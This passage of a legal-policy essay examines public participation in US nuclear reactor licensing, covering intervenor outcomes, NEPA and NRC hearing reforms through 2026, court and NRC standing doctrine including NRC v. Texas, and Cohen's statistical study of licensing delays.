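The record of the early decades mostly supports this view when it comes to the decision to build. Hansell's 1982 guide for intervenors, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proceedings*, warned that the NRC had never refused a utility a licence for a nuclear plant and that a group could spend most of its limited resources on a case it would lose. Still, he recommended intervention for some purposes, because staff who expected cross-examination reviewed a plant more thoroughly. Cotter, then chief judge, had made the same point in 1981.

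Hansell's examples suggest that "without effect" goes too far. At the proposed Black Fox plant in Oklahoma, persistent intervenors drew attention to a discharge permit that would have allowed radioactive material into the Verdigris River, three miles upstream of the water intake for a major Tulsa suburb.

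## The view that outsiders can block too much

The Black Fox intervenors had found a real danger to a suburb's water supply, but the NRC's test for contentions then also allowed much weaker objections. James Tourtellotte's article on the licensing "quagmire" appeared in 1981, eight years before the NRC tightened the test.

The case against the procedures starts with delay, which gives bargaining power even to an opponent who expects to lose. The company may give up or make concessions that have little to do with safety.

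Turnout at hearings also favors opponents. A family living beside a proposed plant has good reason to spend its evenings fighting it, while a customer two counties away who might save a few dollars a month on electricity has almost no reason to attend and probably won't know about the hearing. A few determined objectors can therefore outweigh a much larger number of people who would each have gained a little.

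Law firms still make this case. Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) argues that contested hearings have remained long and costly despite repeated reforms, and that the disputes have sometimes had little to do with public health, safety or the environment. Companies that want licences have an obvious interest in this argument, but in recent years people who want government to do more have also made it.

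### The liberal case against procedure

Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Sax, who had developed his case for citizen lawsuits there half a century earlier. "The Procedure Fetish" (2019) challenges the common arguments that strict procedure makes agencies legitimate and stops industries from capturing them. Bagley thought people judge a government largely by whether it acts competently, promptly and fairly, so an agency that follows every step but achieves little may lose their trust. As for capture, the groups best able to exploit a complicated procedure are often those with the most money and lawyers.

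Delay also protects existing practices. A chemical company can use comments and lawsuits to put off a limit on its emissions and keep emitting in the meantime. Bagley therefore attacked procedures that many liberals had supported as a check on business, because he thought they often obstructed the regulation liberals wanted.

The journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson brought a similar argument to a much wider audience in their book *Abundance* (2025). They argued that laws from the 1970s that helped people fight highways and polluting factories now slow the housing, railways and clean energy that liberals say they want. For example, California's high-speed railway remained unfinished while China built more than 23,000 miles of high-speed line. A solar farm or a transmission line can face the same kind of review and lawsuit as a coal plant, so people worried about climate change may have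 good reason to want fewer openings for objectors.

California's railway is a vivid example but a poor test of this view, because it also had uncertain funding and faced political disputes over its route. A critic who says outsiders block too much has to show that the objectors caused the delay and that the project was worth having. Hearings do not measure public support, and a project's backers are not neutral judges of it. Bagley's point about delay also applies to deregulation, since procedures that hold up a new pollution limit can hold up its repeal.

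### A railway in Utah

The Supreme Court accepted much of this argument in *Seven County* (2025). The case concerned a proposed 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that licenses railways, held six public meetings, received more than 1,900 comments and produced an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages before approving the line in 2021. Eagle County, Colorado, and several environmental groups sued, and the D.C. Circuit cancelled the approval because the Board had not adequately studied the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage.

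All eight justices who took part voted to reverse that decision. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for five of them that judges must give agencies substantial deference on what an impact statement covers and in how much detail. The Board did not have to study oil wells and refineries, because they were separate projects that it did not regulate. Kavanaugh complained that the courts had turned NEPA from a "legislative acorn" into a "judicial oak" that hindered construction.

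The other three justices agreed with the result on narrower grounds. They reasoned that the Board did not have to study harm from the oil a railway would carry, because it had no power to reject the railway over that harm. This reasoning would have settled the Utah case without requiring judges to defer more to agencies in so many others.

Kavanaugh's opinion also reduced what critics gain by winning in court. Even if an impact statement is flawed, a court need not vacate (cancel) the agency's decision unless there is reason to think the agency might have refused the project after a better study. The court can instead remand the matter, sending it back for more work, and leave the approval in force. Critics who relied mainly on the threat of a cancelled permit therefore have less leverage. Agencies must still do the study that *Calvert Cliffs* made enforceable.

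Lower-court decisions have mostly gone the same way. In August 2025 the D.C. Circuit relied on the ruling in upholding federal approval of a gas pipeline in Tennessee. In July 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the NRC's use of a generic environmental analysis of severe accidents in renewing reactor licences, according to *Federal Court Upholds NRC’s Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals* (Patel, 2026). That decision helps the NRC keep severe accidents out of individual cases, much as the agency did with nuclear waste in the 1970s.

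Judicial deference helps an agency less when it has done no study. In August 2025 a federal judge in Florida ordered the government to wind down an immigration detention centre in the Everglades because nobody had prepared a NEPA review. An appeals court suspended the order two weeks later because it thought the centre was probably a state project, which NEPA would not cover. The dispute was therefore about whether the law applied rather than about the quality of a review.

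### Shorter studies and fewer common rules

Congress had started to trim NEPA before the Court did. Amendments in 2023 generally limited impact statements to 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex projects, not counting appendices, and gave agencies two years to finish them. A budget law of July 2025 let a project's sponsor pay a fee for a faster review, with a one-year deadline for an impact statement.

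In December 2025 the House of Representatives passed a more ambitious bill, the SPEED Act, by 221 votes to 196. It included a 150-day deadline for lawsuits, which opponents had often had six years to file, and limits on judges' power to cancel an approval. It also required anyone who sued to have raised the issue in comments first. Under that provision, even a neighbour with a good objection could not have sued if they learned of the project after the comment period.

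Without waiting for Congress, the Council on Environmental Quality in 2025 withdrew the NEPA rules it had issued for the whole government since 1978, and it confirmed the withdrawal in January 2026. Agencies now follow their own procedures, and some have made public comment on a draft impact statement optional. Losing that comment period may hurt critics more than a page limit does, because the draft is often their first chance to see a project in detail while the agency can still change it.

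### Eighteen months to license a reactor

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to finish any hearings within 24 months of accepting a reactor application and to decide on the application within 25, if the company uses an approved design at or next to an existing nuclear site. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on May 23, 2025, directed the agency to decide on any new reactor within 18 months and on the continued operation of an existing one within a year, and to "streamline the public hearings process".

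The NRC started with small changes. A November 2025 rule removed some hearing regulations that the agency considered duplicative or inconsistent with statutes. The NRC did not invite comments because it regarded the changes as purely procedural.

It gave the same reason for skipping comments on an NRC rule of April 2026, which undid part of the agency's response to *Calvert Cliffs*. Since 1972 the regulations had listed environmental findings for the official or board in charge of a mandatory hearing. That person or board had to:

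- decide whether the agency had met NEPA's main requirements;
- weigh the conflicting factors independently;
- decide whether to issue the permit after comparing costs, benefits and reasonable alternatives;
- judge whether the staff's environmental review was adequate.

The rule deleted this list, effective May 15, 2026. The NRC reasoned that *Calvert Cliffs* had required a hearing to reach findings on the environment only if it also had to reach findings on safety. The agency had deleted the matching list of safety findings from its hearing rules in 2007, so it concluded that it could delete the environmental list too.

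The NRC has met the opinion's demand for equal treatment by removing both sets of findings from the hearing. This reading is clever, but it is hard to reconcile with the opinion's instruction that boards check the staff's work in uncontested cases.

### Five minutes each

The April rule allowed the NRC to turn the mandatory hearing into a public meeting in June. The hearing had already shrunk a good deal. In the 1970s licensing boards conducted it and examined many issues in detail. Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises nuclear companies, says in *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* that some cases took years, partly because companies made major changes to their applications. Few utilities sought permits over the next 30 years, so there were few hearings. In 2010 the commissioners decided to conduct the hearings for combined construction and operating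 licences themselves, and in 2024 they simplified the process again. The Natrium reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, went through the 2024 version.

At the new meeting, the staff describe the application and the review, and the company may give a presentation. The public then has up to three hours to comment, with a limit of five minutes per speaker. If everyone uses the full time, 36 people can speak. Staff answer the questions they can during the meeting, accept written comments for two more weeks and then publish a summary with further answers.

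One of the NRC's arguments for the change is that people will speak when it can still do some good. In a June 2026 announcement, the agency pointed out that the old hearing often came after much of the technical work was finished. That criticism is fair, and close to what Ebbin and Kasper said about hearings in 1974. A resident who knows that a road floods every spring can tell the staff before they review the evacuation plan, though the staff do not have to change anything in response.

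In *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing Effective June 8, 2026*, Three Mile Island Alert, a Pennsylvania group that monitors nuclear plants, objected to the change. It complained mainly that the hearing now takes place before the safety and environmental reviews exist, and so cannot test them. The hearing produces no findings and binds nobody. The group also called it "fiction" that the NRC had escaped the old conflict between regulating nuclear power and promoting it.

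"Fiction" is too strong a word for an agency that can still refuse a licence, but the group has some evidence. The June announcement describes the agency's work as including "enabling the deployment of nuclear power for the benefit of society". The executive order also directs the NRC to consider nuclear power's benefits to the economy and national security in licensing decisions. The NRC dropped the independent check as its instructions on promoting nuclear power grew stronger.

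The old hearing had few supporters, however. Idaho National Laboratory, a federal nuclear research centre, recommended abolishing it in a 2023 report on licensing. Nine former NRC commissioners also opposed it in 2025, but it was the only hearing they opposed, so their position does not support cutting back contested hearings, where outsiders have rights as parties.

Congress may remove the mandatory hearing altogether. The Efficient Nuclear Licensing Hearings Act would do so, and it has one Republican and two Democratic sponsors in the House (Exchange Monitor, 2026). Morgan Lewis lists a Senate bill with the same aim.

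### A clock for contested hearings

The NRC asked for comments on its March 2026 proposal to change contested hearings. The proposal aimed to finish most of these hearings within 8 to 14 months, because the existing schedule would usually have overrun the President's deadlines by a wide margin. Under that schedule, the stage from the start of the evidentiary hearing process to a decision was supposed to take about nine months, but on average it took substantially longer.

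The NRC published the final rule on November 3, 2026, and it applies to hearing notices issued from December 3, as Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings*, an analysis for investors, explains. It sorts cases into three tracks:

| Track | Typical case | Time to request a hearing | Target for finishing, counted from the hearing notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A new reactor without an already approved design | 60 days | 262 days |
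| Focused | Most licence renewals and amendments | 45 days | 217 days |
| Expedited | Some small increases in a plant's power | 30 days | 147 to 162 days |

Once a board admits a contention, it has 135 days to decide it in a Standard case and 110 days in a Focused case. It can take longer only in "extraordinary circumstances". The hearing does not have to start early if the staff cannot yet take a position or a party plans to ask for a ruling without a hearing. These exceptions should help some intervenors. Boards no longer have to hold oral hearings by default, and the staff no longer have to compile a hearing file for the parties.

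The NRC dropped two provisions that would have burdened petitioners. One would have required them to present more of their evidence at the start. The other would have split the decisions on standing and contentions into separate rounds, which Pillsbury, another law firm, described as an effort to save resources. The agency also added 10 to 20 days to several deadlines, and people can still represent themselves. It had received 33 distinct comments. Gayed thinks it was trying to write a rule that would survive a lawsuit, in which case the prospect of judicial review helped the critics.

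The rule does not change the tests for standing and contentions, but a short deadline can also keep people out. A company may spend years preparing an application, while a volunteer group may have 30 days to read it, find an expert and write contentions that meet the 1989 test. Morgan Lewis' *Up & Atom* expects the new deadlines to demand more effort earlier in a case. Most local groups, unlike a utility, cannot hire more lawyers to handle the extra work.

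It is also unclear how much the rule will help companies. The NRC expects about 15 licensing cases a year to attract hearing requests, with boards granting requests in roughly nine of them and about five reaching an evidentiary hearing. Applicants, petitioners and the agency together would spend $46.5 million a year on contested cases instead of $59.9 million, and an applicant's average work on a case would fall from 3,925 hours to 3,025. These savings are modest for an industry that builds reactors. Starting up plants sooner would be a larger benefit, but the rule can make that happen only where a hearing was causing the delay.

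### Where the three views part

People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about whether the changes are an improvement. Their disagreement comes down to six questions:

- Who gets in? A test that spares a company from baseless claims may also exclude a neighbour with a sound objection and no expert.
- What does participation change, and what does it cost? Safer plants could justify some delay, but not if the hearings rarely affect the design.
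- Does the agency have to answer? Critics have little power if officials can thank them for their comments and carry on.
- Whose comments count? Bagley's worry about well-funded groups is serious if industry lawyers are the ones who get rules changed.
- Who pays? A right to cross-examine engineers is worth little to a group that cannot afford an engineer of its own.
- Can outsiders start a case? Someone who can only react to an application has no way to raise a danger at a plant that already has its licence.

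## Who may take part: standing and party status

Critics have to show that they are entitled to be heard before they can argue about a reactor. The agency decides who can join its proceeding. If the case goes to court, critics may have to show this again, because judges decide separately who can challenge the result.

The NRC's test for standing comes from section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act. Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", which the Supreme Court reads to require a plaintiff with a personal stake. Congress can add other conditions. One is the "party aggrieved" rule for NRC licensing orders, which comes from the Hobbs Act of 1950.

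Some opponents of Holtec, a company that wanted to store spent reactor fuel in Lea County, New Mexico, had standing in court but were not admitted as parties to the licensing hearing. They were organisations with members who lived or worked a few miles from the site. In *Beyond Nuclear, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2024), the D.C. Circuit accepted that the risk of radiation and of falling property values gave them standing. But the NRC had rejected all their contentions and refused to admit them as parties, so they could challenge only that refusal and not the licence itself. An agency may also admit someone who would lack standing in court. That person can take a full part in the hearing but still needs a concrete injury to appeal.

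### How court standing grew and shrank

Until the 1960s, people who sued over an agency's decision usually had money at stake. That began to change with *Scenic Hudson Preservation Conference v. Federal Power Commission* (1965), which concerned Consolidated Edison's proposed hydroelectric plant at Storm King Mountain on the Hudson River. A federal appeals court held that a group with a proven special interest in scenery, conservation and recreation could challenge the plant's licence, and sent the licence back for more study.

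*Office of Communication of United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1966) extended the idea to an agency's own hearings. A church body and residents of Jackson, Mississippi, opposed renewing the licence of a television station they accused of discriminating against Black viewers. The Federal Communications Commission thought only people with an economic injury or signal interference could take part. Judge Warren Burger ruled that the Commission had to let responsible representatives of the audience take part too.

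Burger also gave agencies "broad discretion" over how many such people to admit and on what terms. According to Environmental Law Reporter, the same court quoted that passage in 1974 in *BPI v. Atomic Energy Commission*, when it let the Commission require specific objections at the outset. The people shut out lived 30 to 40 miles from the Prairie Island reactors in Minnesota, close enough to have a sufficient interest.

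In *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), a dispute over a Disney ski resort in California's Mineral King valley, the Supreme Court accepted that damage to a landscape could count as an injury but required the person suing to be among those injured. The Sierra Club had relied on its long record in conservation and had not claimed that its members used the valley. The club then amended its complaint to add that claim, and the lawsuit continued.

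In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), neighbours of two planned Duke Power nuclear plants argued that the federal cap of $560 million on total damages from a reactor accident was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court gave them standing because the plants' normal operation would warm nearby lakes and release a little radiation, and because the company probably would not finish the plants without the cap. It did not decide whether the chance of an accident, the subject of their complaint, would have been enough for standing. The neighbours lost on the merits.

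In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), Justice Antonin Scalia set out the test in the form that courts now use. A plaintiff must show:

1. an injury that is concrete, personal and "actual or imminent";
2. causation, meaning that the injury is fairly traceable to the conduct under challenge;
3. redress, meaning that a favourable ruling would probably cure or reduce the injury.

The plaintiffs in *Lujan* objected to a rule that excused federal agencies from consulting about the effects of their overseas projects on endangered species. Two of the plaintiffs' members had travelled to Egypt and Sri Lanka, where such projects threatened crocodiles, elephants and leopards, and hoped to return "some day". Scalia thought this hope too vague to give them standing. The Endangered Species Act let "any person" sue, but he held that Congress could not turn the public's interest in lawful government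 into an individual right to sue.

A footnote in *Lujan*, important to critics of local projects, relaxes the standing requirements for neighbours. Someone who lives beside the site of a proposed dam can sue over a missing environmental impact statement without proving that the study would have stopped the dam. The D.C. Circuit cited this footnote in the Holtec case.

The Court was also fairly generous in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000). A waste company in South Carolina had exceeded its mercury limit 489 times. The trial judge found no proven harm to the river, but residents had stopped swimming and fishing there because they reasonably feared the pollution. The Court held that this was enough of an injury, and that fines paid to the government would redress it by discouraging more violations.

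Later cases were stricter. *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009) concerned Forest Service rules that exempted small timber sales and similar projects from public notice, comment and appeal. The majority required the Sierra Club to name a member with definite plans to visit an affected forest. The four dissenting justices thought some of the club's more than 700,000 members were bound to visit one. The majority also held that losing a right to comment is an injury only if the loss threatens a concrete interest of the plaintiff's.

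In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists feared that the government would intercept their calls to contacts abroad. The Court, divided five to four, required harm that was "certainly impending", though it acknowledged that some of its earlier cases had accepted a "substantial risk". The plaintiffs had also spent money to avoid surveillance, but the Court held that this spending did not give them standing.

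In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that doctors who opposed abortion lacked standing to challenge FDA decisions that had made the abortion drug mifepristone easier to obtain. The doctors neither prescribed nor used the drug, and the Court found their predicted injuries too speculative. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that they could take their objections to the agency, Congress or the President, and he accepted that there might be nobody else with standing to sue.

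### A small chance of a large harm

This test suits a polluted river better than a possible disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 5,000 of the 5 million people living around it. On average, that is half a death a year, or 20 over a 40-year licence. But one resident's chance of dying this way is only 1 in 10 million a year, and the reactor has a better than 99 percent chance of running for 40 years without such an accident.

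No resident can call that death "certainly impending". Redress is also a problem, because if a missing safety valve accounts for half the danger, winning the case would only cut a resident's risk from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 20 million a year. Each resident's stake looks trivial, although the combined stake is 10 lives. After an accident, thousands of plaintiffs would have clear standing, but it would be too late for a court to prevent the harm.

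Judges have sometimes added up small risks across a group's members. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit let the Natural Resources Defense Council challenge a rule on an ozone-destroying pesticide because the rule would probably give skin cancer to two to four of its nearly half a million members. Each member's lifetime risk was about 1 in 200,000, close to the 1 in 250,000 over 40 years in the invented example. The reasoning is hard to reconcile with *Summers*, which rejected statistics about unnamed members.

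In practice, people who live close to a hazardous site usually find a more ordinary injury to plead, such as warm water or a house that has lost value. It is much harder for people who share a danger with the whole country. (The Court did let a state sue over climate change in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, which a later section covers.)

### Fifty miles from a reactor

Because the NRC is an agency rather than a court, it does not have to follow Article III's limits on standing. In its 1976 decision on the proposed Pebble Springs reactors in Oregon, it chose to use "contemporaneous judicial concepts of standing" anyway, because it thought hearings worked better when opponents had a concrete stake in the outcome. Neither a general concern about regulation nor a customer's interest in cheaper electricity is enough to give someone standing under these concepts.

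The Commission makes standing easier to establish for people near a reactor. Anyone who lives within 50 miles, or has frequent contacts there, can oppose a construction permit, an operating licence, a renewal or certain licence amendments without separately proving an injury. A circle of that radius covers almost 7,900 square miles. Once admitted, a person can raise any acceptable contention that might lead to refusal of the licence, even one unrelated to the injury that gave them standing.

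In 2009 the companies behind two proposed reactors, Calvert Cliffs 3 in Maryland and Fermi 3 in Michigan, argued that this presumption was out of date after *Lujan*. They said an accident was so unlikely that any injury to someone living 50 miles away was hypothetical. The Commission rejected the argument in both cases. According to the NRC's history of its standing rules, the Commission called the presumption "simply a shortcut" and saw no conflict with the courts' test. It reasoned that people within 50 miles would face a realistic threat if a reactor did release radioactive material, and that the presumption did not depend on how likely the release was.

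That answer is not entirely convincing, since courts applying *Lujan* do consider whether an injury is imminent. The Calvert Cliffs licensing board gave two better reasons. First, when petitions are due, the only estimate of accident risk is the one in the company's application, so requiring a minimum probability would make opponents accept the figures they wanted to dispute. Second, the Atomic Energy Act governs who may appear before the NRC, even if the courts' test is stricter, and the presumption is a reasonable reading of the Act.

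### Parties by permission

Pebble Springs also created discretionary intervention, which let a licensing board admit someone who lacked standing but might still be useful. The board weighs six factors. Those in favour of admission are:

- how much the person would help to build a sound record;
- the nature and extent of the person's property, financial or other interest;
- how an order in the case might affect that interest.

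Those against it are:

- whether the person has other ways to protect the interest;
- whether existing parties already represent it;
- whether the person would broaden or delay the case inappropriately.

A retired reactor engineer who lives 400 miles away might be admitted on the first factor alone, if nobody else in the case understood the cooling system. James Tourtellotte, the NRC lawyer who led the hearing reforms of the 1980s, wanted to abolish the procedure because he thought boards used it too freely and without explaining why. The Commission kept it and wrote it into the rules in 2004, but a board could now consider such a request only if another petitioner had already shown standing and submitted an acceptable contention. The engineer's request alone could therefore not lead to a hearing.

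In March 2026 the NRC proposed to eliminate discretionary intervention. It reasoned that the law did not require the procedure, that assessing requests took time, and that boards had hardly ever granted one. It found that boards had granted two requests since 2004. One was from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, which had standing anyway, and the Commission reversed the other on appeal. Because so few requests succeed, eliminating the procedure would make little practical difference to critics, though it would remove the only route for an expert with no personal stake.

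The same proposal would affect small groups more immediately by requiring every organisation to appear through a lawyer. This would include local governments, which can now send another authorised representative. The NRC complained that non-lawyers often misunderstood its procedures and made arguments that a board could not consider.

The proposal did not change the 50-mile presumption. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that supports nuclear power, asked in its comments on the proposal (*NIA Public Comments*) for "consistent and strict application" of the standing and contention tests to late challenges.

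### Texas, Fasken and the waste store

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) shows why party status matters. Interim Storage Partners wanted to store at least 5,000 metric tons of spent fuel, and perhaps eventually 40,000, above ground in Andrews County, Texas. The site is in the Permian Basin, a huge oilfield where Fasken owns hundreds of thousands of acres.

Governor Greg Abbott wrote to the NRC that the plan was dangerous and asked it to refuse the licence. A Texas environmental agency worried that "interim" storage would become permanent, and Fasken warned of contamination. The NRC answered these comments in its final environmental impact statement, which spent 173 of its 684 pages summarising and responding to public comments. The NRC then recommended the licence and granted it for 40 years.

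Texas never asked to become a party, and the NRC rejected Fasken's request even though it agreed that the project might affect the company's interests. The Fifth Circuit later cancelled the licence, accepting Texas and Fasken's argument that federal law did not allow private companies to store spent fuel away from a reactor.

Kavanaugh, writing for six justices, did not decide whether the licence was lawful. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets any aggrieved "person" sue, but the Hobbs Act, passed four years later, gives that right only to a "party". Under the Atomic Energy Act, an outsider becomes a party only when the NRC admits them. Submitting comments does not make someone a party, even if the NRC invited the comments. Kavanaugh compared them to an amicus brief, in which an outsider offers a court information and arguments without joining the lawsuit.

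Fasken also argued that the NRC should have admitted it as a party. Kavanaugh replied that the company had already taken that complaint to the D.C. Circuit and lost, and could not start again in another court. In the D.C. Circuit, Fasken had argued that it met the NRC's intervention rules but had not questioned whether the rules were legal.

The last argument was that courts can always stop an agency from acting wholly outside its powers, even at the request of a non-party. Kavanaugh limited that exception to cases where an agency violates a specific prohibition and the injured person has no other adequate route to court. He thought Texas and Fasken were having an ordinary dispute over a statute's meaning, and had been free to seek party status and appeal a refusal.

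Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He saw the safety review, the environmental review and any hearing as parts of one proceeding that led to a single licensing decision. He thought Texas and Fasken were parties because they had taken part in the environmental review, without which the NRC could not have issued the licence.

Gorsuch also objected that the NRC had promised affected people a hearing and then used its contention rules to keep them out. He compared letting an agency choose who may sue it to letting a fox guard the henhouse. The Pacific Legal Foundation (2025), whose brief he cited, also argued that the government's reading let the NRC shield itself from judicial scrutiny.

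The majority has the better reading of "party", since the Act uses that word for people the NRC has admitted to a proceeding. It was also right that Texas had passed up its chance to become a party, although the NRC invited petitions in 2018 and didn't publish the draft impact statement until May 2020. A state that waited to read the draft would have needed a good reason for petitioning late.

Gorsuch overstated the agency's control, because a court can review a refusal to admit someone as a party. The court can also consider whether a project is legal if the petitioner raises that as a contention. Beyond Nuclear did so in the Holtec case, and the D.C. Circuit considered its legal argument before rejecting it. Fasken had not raised the NRC's authority in its petition to intervene, so it was partly responsible for its difficulty.

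But Gorsuch identified a weakness in the NRC's position. The 1990 appeals court decision that upheld its contention rules relied on *Chevron*, a doctrine of deference to agencies that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. He suggested that someone should challenge the rules again. If that challenge succeeded, many more critics might become parties and so gain the right to sue.

The ruling quickly affected Holtec, whose licence the Fifth Circuit had also cancelled. On June 30, 2025, the Supreme Court set that judgment aside and told the lower court to reconsider, according to SCOTUSblog's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Fasken Land and Minerals, Ltd*. The Hobbs Act also governs challenges to other agencies, including the Federal Communications Commission and the Surface Transportation Board, as the Department of Justice's *United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Fasken Land and Minerals,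 Ltd* notes. Those agencies' statutes may make it easier to become a party.

### Does strict standing keep courts out of politics?

Scalia defended strict standing long before *Lujan*, in a 1983 essay titled *The Doctrine of Standing as an Essential Element of the Separation of Powers*. He argued that courts exist to protect individuals and minorities, and that elected officials should deal with harms that fall on everyone, because a majority can protect itself by voting. He also argued that if anyone could sue over any breach of the law, judges would end up supervising the whole government on behalf of whoever had the best lawyers.

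The mifepristone case is a good example of what he had in mind. The doctors disagreed with a policy that did not regulate them, and a looser test would have let judges decide a bitter national dispute at the doctors' request. The rule can therefore protect an agency that liberals support as easily as one they distrust.

Cass Sunstein, a law professor, attacked the rule in *What's Standing After Lujan?* (1992). He found no historical basis for stopping Congress from letting any citizen sue, and thought the injury test favoured regulated companies over the people whom regulation protects. A company that loses a licence can always point to lost money, but when an agency is too lenient, the public can usually point only to a slightly higher risk. The test is therefore hardly a neutral way to keep judges out of politics, because it gives an agency that fears lawsuits more reason to worry about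 being too strict than too lax.

The cases also suggest that strict standing does little to keep courts out of local disputes. The Sierra Club lost in 1972, then returned to court with members who visited the valley. Duke Power's neighbours relied on the warming of a lake for standing to challenge a national law on accident damages. The rule mostly requires critics to find the right plaintiff, which is fairly easy for a project beside a river but nearly impossible when a danger has no particular location, as with an AI model released to the whole country.

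Scalia's remedy also works least well for rare disasters. Voters notice dirty air and can punish a government that permits it, but a badly run reactor may look like a safe one for decades, so they have nothing to react to until the accident. Kavanaugh's advice to take objections to the agency helps only while the agency has to consider them, and the plaintiffs in *Summers* complained that an agency had abolished that opportunity.

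The NRC's experience is some evidence against the common worry that looser standing rules would overwhelm courts with lawsuits. The agency has long opened its proceedings to people living across whole regions around the reactors it licenses, and relied on the contention test to turn people away. Critics still face a demanding system, but a tribunal can evidently admit people with a small stake and still refuse to hear a poor argument.

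## What participation changed, and how much delay it caused

Intervenors found it easier to get into a reactor hearing than to win one. Cohen counted what they achieved in a sample of 116 reactors that utilities sought permits to build between 1966 and 1974. She left out later reactors at a site if their history matched the first one's. Of the 92 cases that ended before 1977, a third had well-funded intervenors, whom Cohen called "major."

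### How the objections ended

Cohen worked from the published decisions and sorted the objections into six groups:

- the form of the environmental review, such as whether it had properly weighed the need for the plant;
- technical environmental harm, such as damage from warm cooling water;
- safety in normal operation, mostly routine releases of radiation;
- accidents;
- quality assurance in construction, evacuation plans and security;
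- process, meaning complaints about the hearing itself, such as a biased board.

Cohen then graded the final outcome of each issue, which took some judgement. At Nine Mile Point 2, opponents forced the Commission to consider whether saving energy could replace part of the plant's output. She scored this as a major victory, although the utility still got its permit. Soon afterwards, the utility postponed the plant for a year because demand for electricity had fallen. At the Bailly plant in Indiana, opponents argued that construction would change the groundwater level and damage a neighbouring lakeshore park. Construction stopped several times for further hearings, but the objection ultimately failed and Cohen scored it as a defeat.

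Cohen's table covers 103 issues, excluding complaints about process. Boards rejected or deferred 87 of them. Intervenors won four outright, all concerning the environment. They obtained minor changes on three others and extra monitoring or tests on seven. The outcome of the remaining two is unknown. Intervenors won nothing on accidents and quality assurance, because boards ruled that none of those 32 issues belonged in an individual licensing case.

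Cohen concluded that intervenors had a "negligible effect on plant design" at the plant in dispute, but she thought they had more influence on general rules, as the Calvert Cliffs committee did. Repeated objections about emergency core cooling, the backup system that keeps a reactor from overheating in an accident, helped to produce design rules for every commercial plant. Consolidated Edison shut down its Indian Point 1 reactor rather than pay for the equipment they required.

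### Which objections went with delay

Cohen also tested the complaint that intervenors held up permits. She used regression, a statistical method that estimates how many months go with each factor when the other factors stay the same. Her factors were the year of the application and the kinds of objection raised. (She tried the reactor's manufacturer, engineering firm and type as well, but none of them made a consistent difference.) A plant whose owner applied in 1966 and met no objections would have waited about 15.1 months for its permit. Each kind of objection changed that estimate as follows:

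| Objection raised | Change in months | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | +11.2 | 3.5 |
| Quality assurance, evacuation, security | +7.1 | 3.2 |
| Form of the environmental review | +6.4 | 3.4 |
| Safety in normal operation | +0.5 | 3.3 |
| Technical environmental harm | −2.2 | 2.9 |
| Process | −3.7 | 2.9 |

The standard error measures how uncertain each estimate is, and the true figure probably lies within two standard errors of the estimate. Accident objections were therefore associated with between 4 and 18 extra months. The figure for environmental reviews could be anywhere from zero to 13 months, and the estimates in the last three rows are too close to zero to mean much.

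The result for process counts against the theory that opponents stalled plants with legal manoeuvres. Complaints about process appeared in 94 percent of the contested cases with major intervenors, so if manoeuvring, or the mere presence of opponents, had slowed the cases down, this row should show a large positive number.

The year of application mattered as much as any objection. Applying in 1970 instead of 1966 added 13.7 months, which Cohen attributed partly to a heavier caseload and partly to the new environmental reviews. Her model predicts 29 months for a 1970 application without objections and 40 months for one with an objection about accidents.

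In the cases from 1970, five uncontested plants waited 30 months on average and six contested ones waited 40, but the ten-month difference is not a reliable measure of the delay opponents caused. Limerick in Pennsylvania, the slowest of the contested cases, took 51 months mainly because a river commission had not yet approved its cooling water. Forked River in New Jersey, which was uncontested, waited 37 months, largely because it took 26 months to assemble a licensing board. The average of 30 also leaves out Hope Creek, which nobody contested at its final site. It took 57 months because the utility had to move it after a contested review found too many people living near the original site.

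A more basic problem is that intervenors were likely to raise accidents as an issue where a reactor's design or location was worrying, and the Commission's staff might have spent longer on such a plant anyway. At Duke Power's Catawba plant, the board rejected the intervenors' case on emergency cooling, but the board and the staff had their own concerns about the system. The permit took 35 months, and the regression cannot show how much of that time was due to the intervenors and how much to the Commission's own doubts. To separate the two, Cohen would have needed data on equally troublesome plants that nobody opposed.

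Cohen blamed the delays mainly on the Commission's uncertainty about reactor safety. She noted that boards could have dismissed the accident issues as generic at the start, but usually let the parties discuss them first. This is good evidence that the boards took the issues seriously. It also means intervenors never won on the objections associated with the longest delays, which helps explain why utilities found the hearings so exasperating.

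### Blame for a twelve-year wait

Intervenors could also delay a plant they had never opposed. No private group contested the Tennessee Valley Authority's 1974 application for its Hartsville reactors, yet the permit took 32 months. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, judged about seven of those months unnecessary. Roughly three came from a nationwide pause in permits in 1976, which followed the appeals court rulings on Midland and Vermont Yankee that the Supreme Court later reversed. Much of the rest came from slow work by the Commission, which took 57 days to accept the application for review when its rules generally allowed 30, and by the licensing board, which needed more than a year to prepare for and open the hearing.

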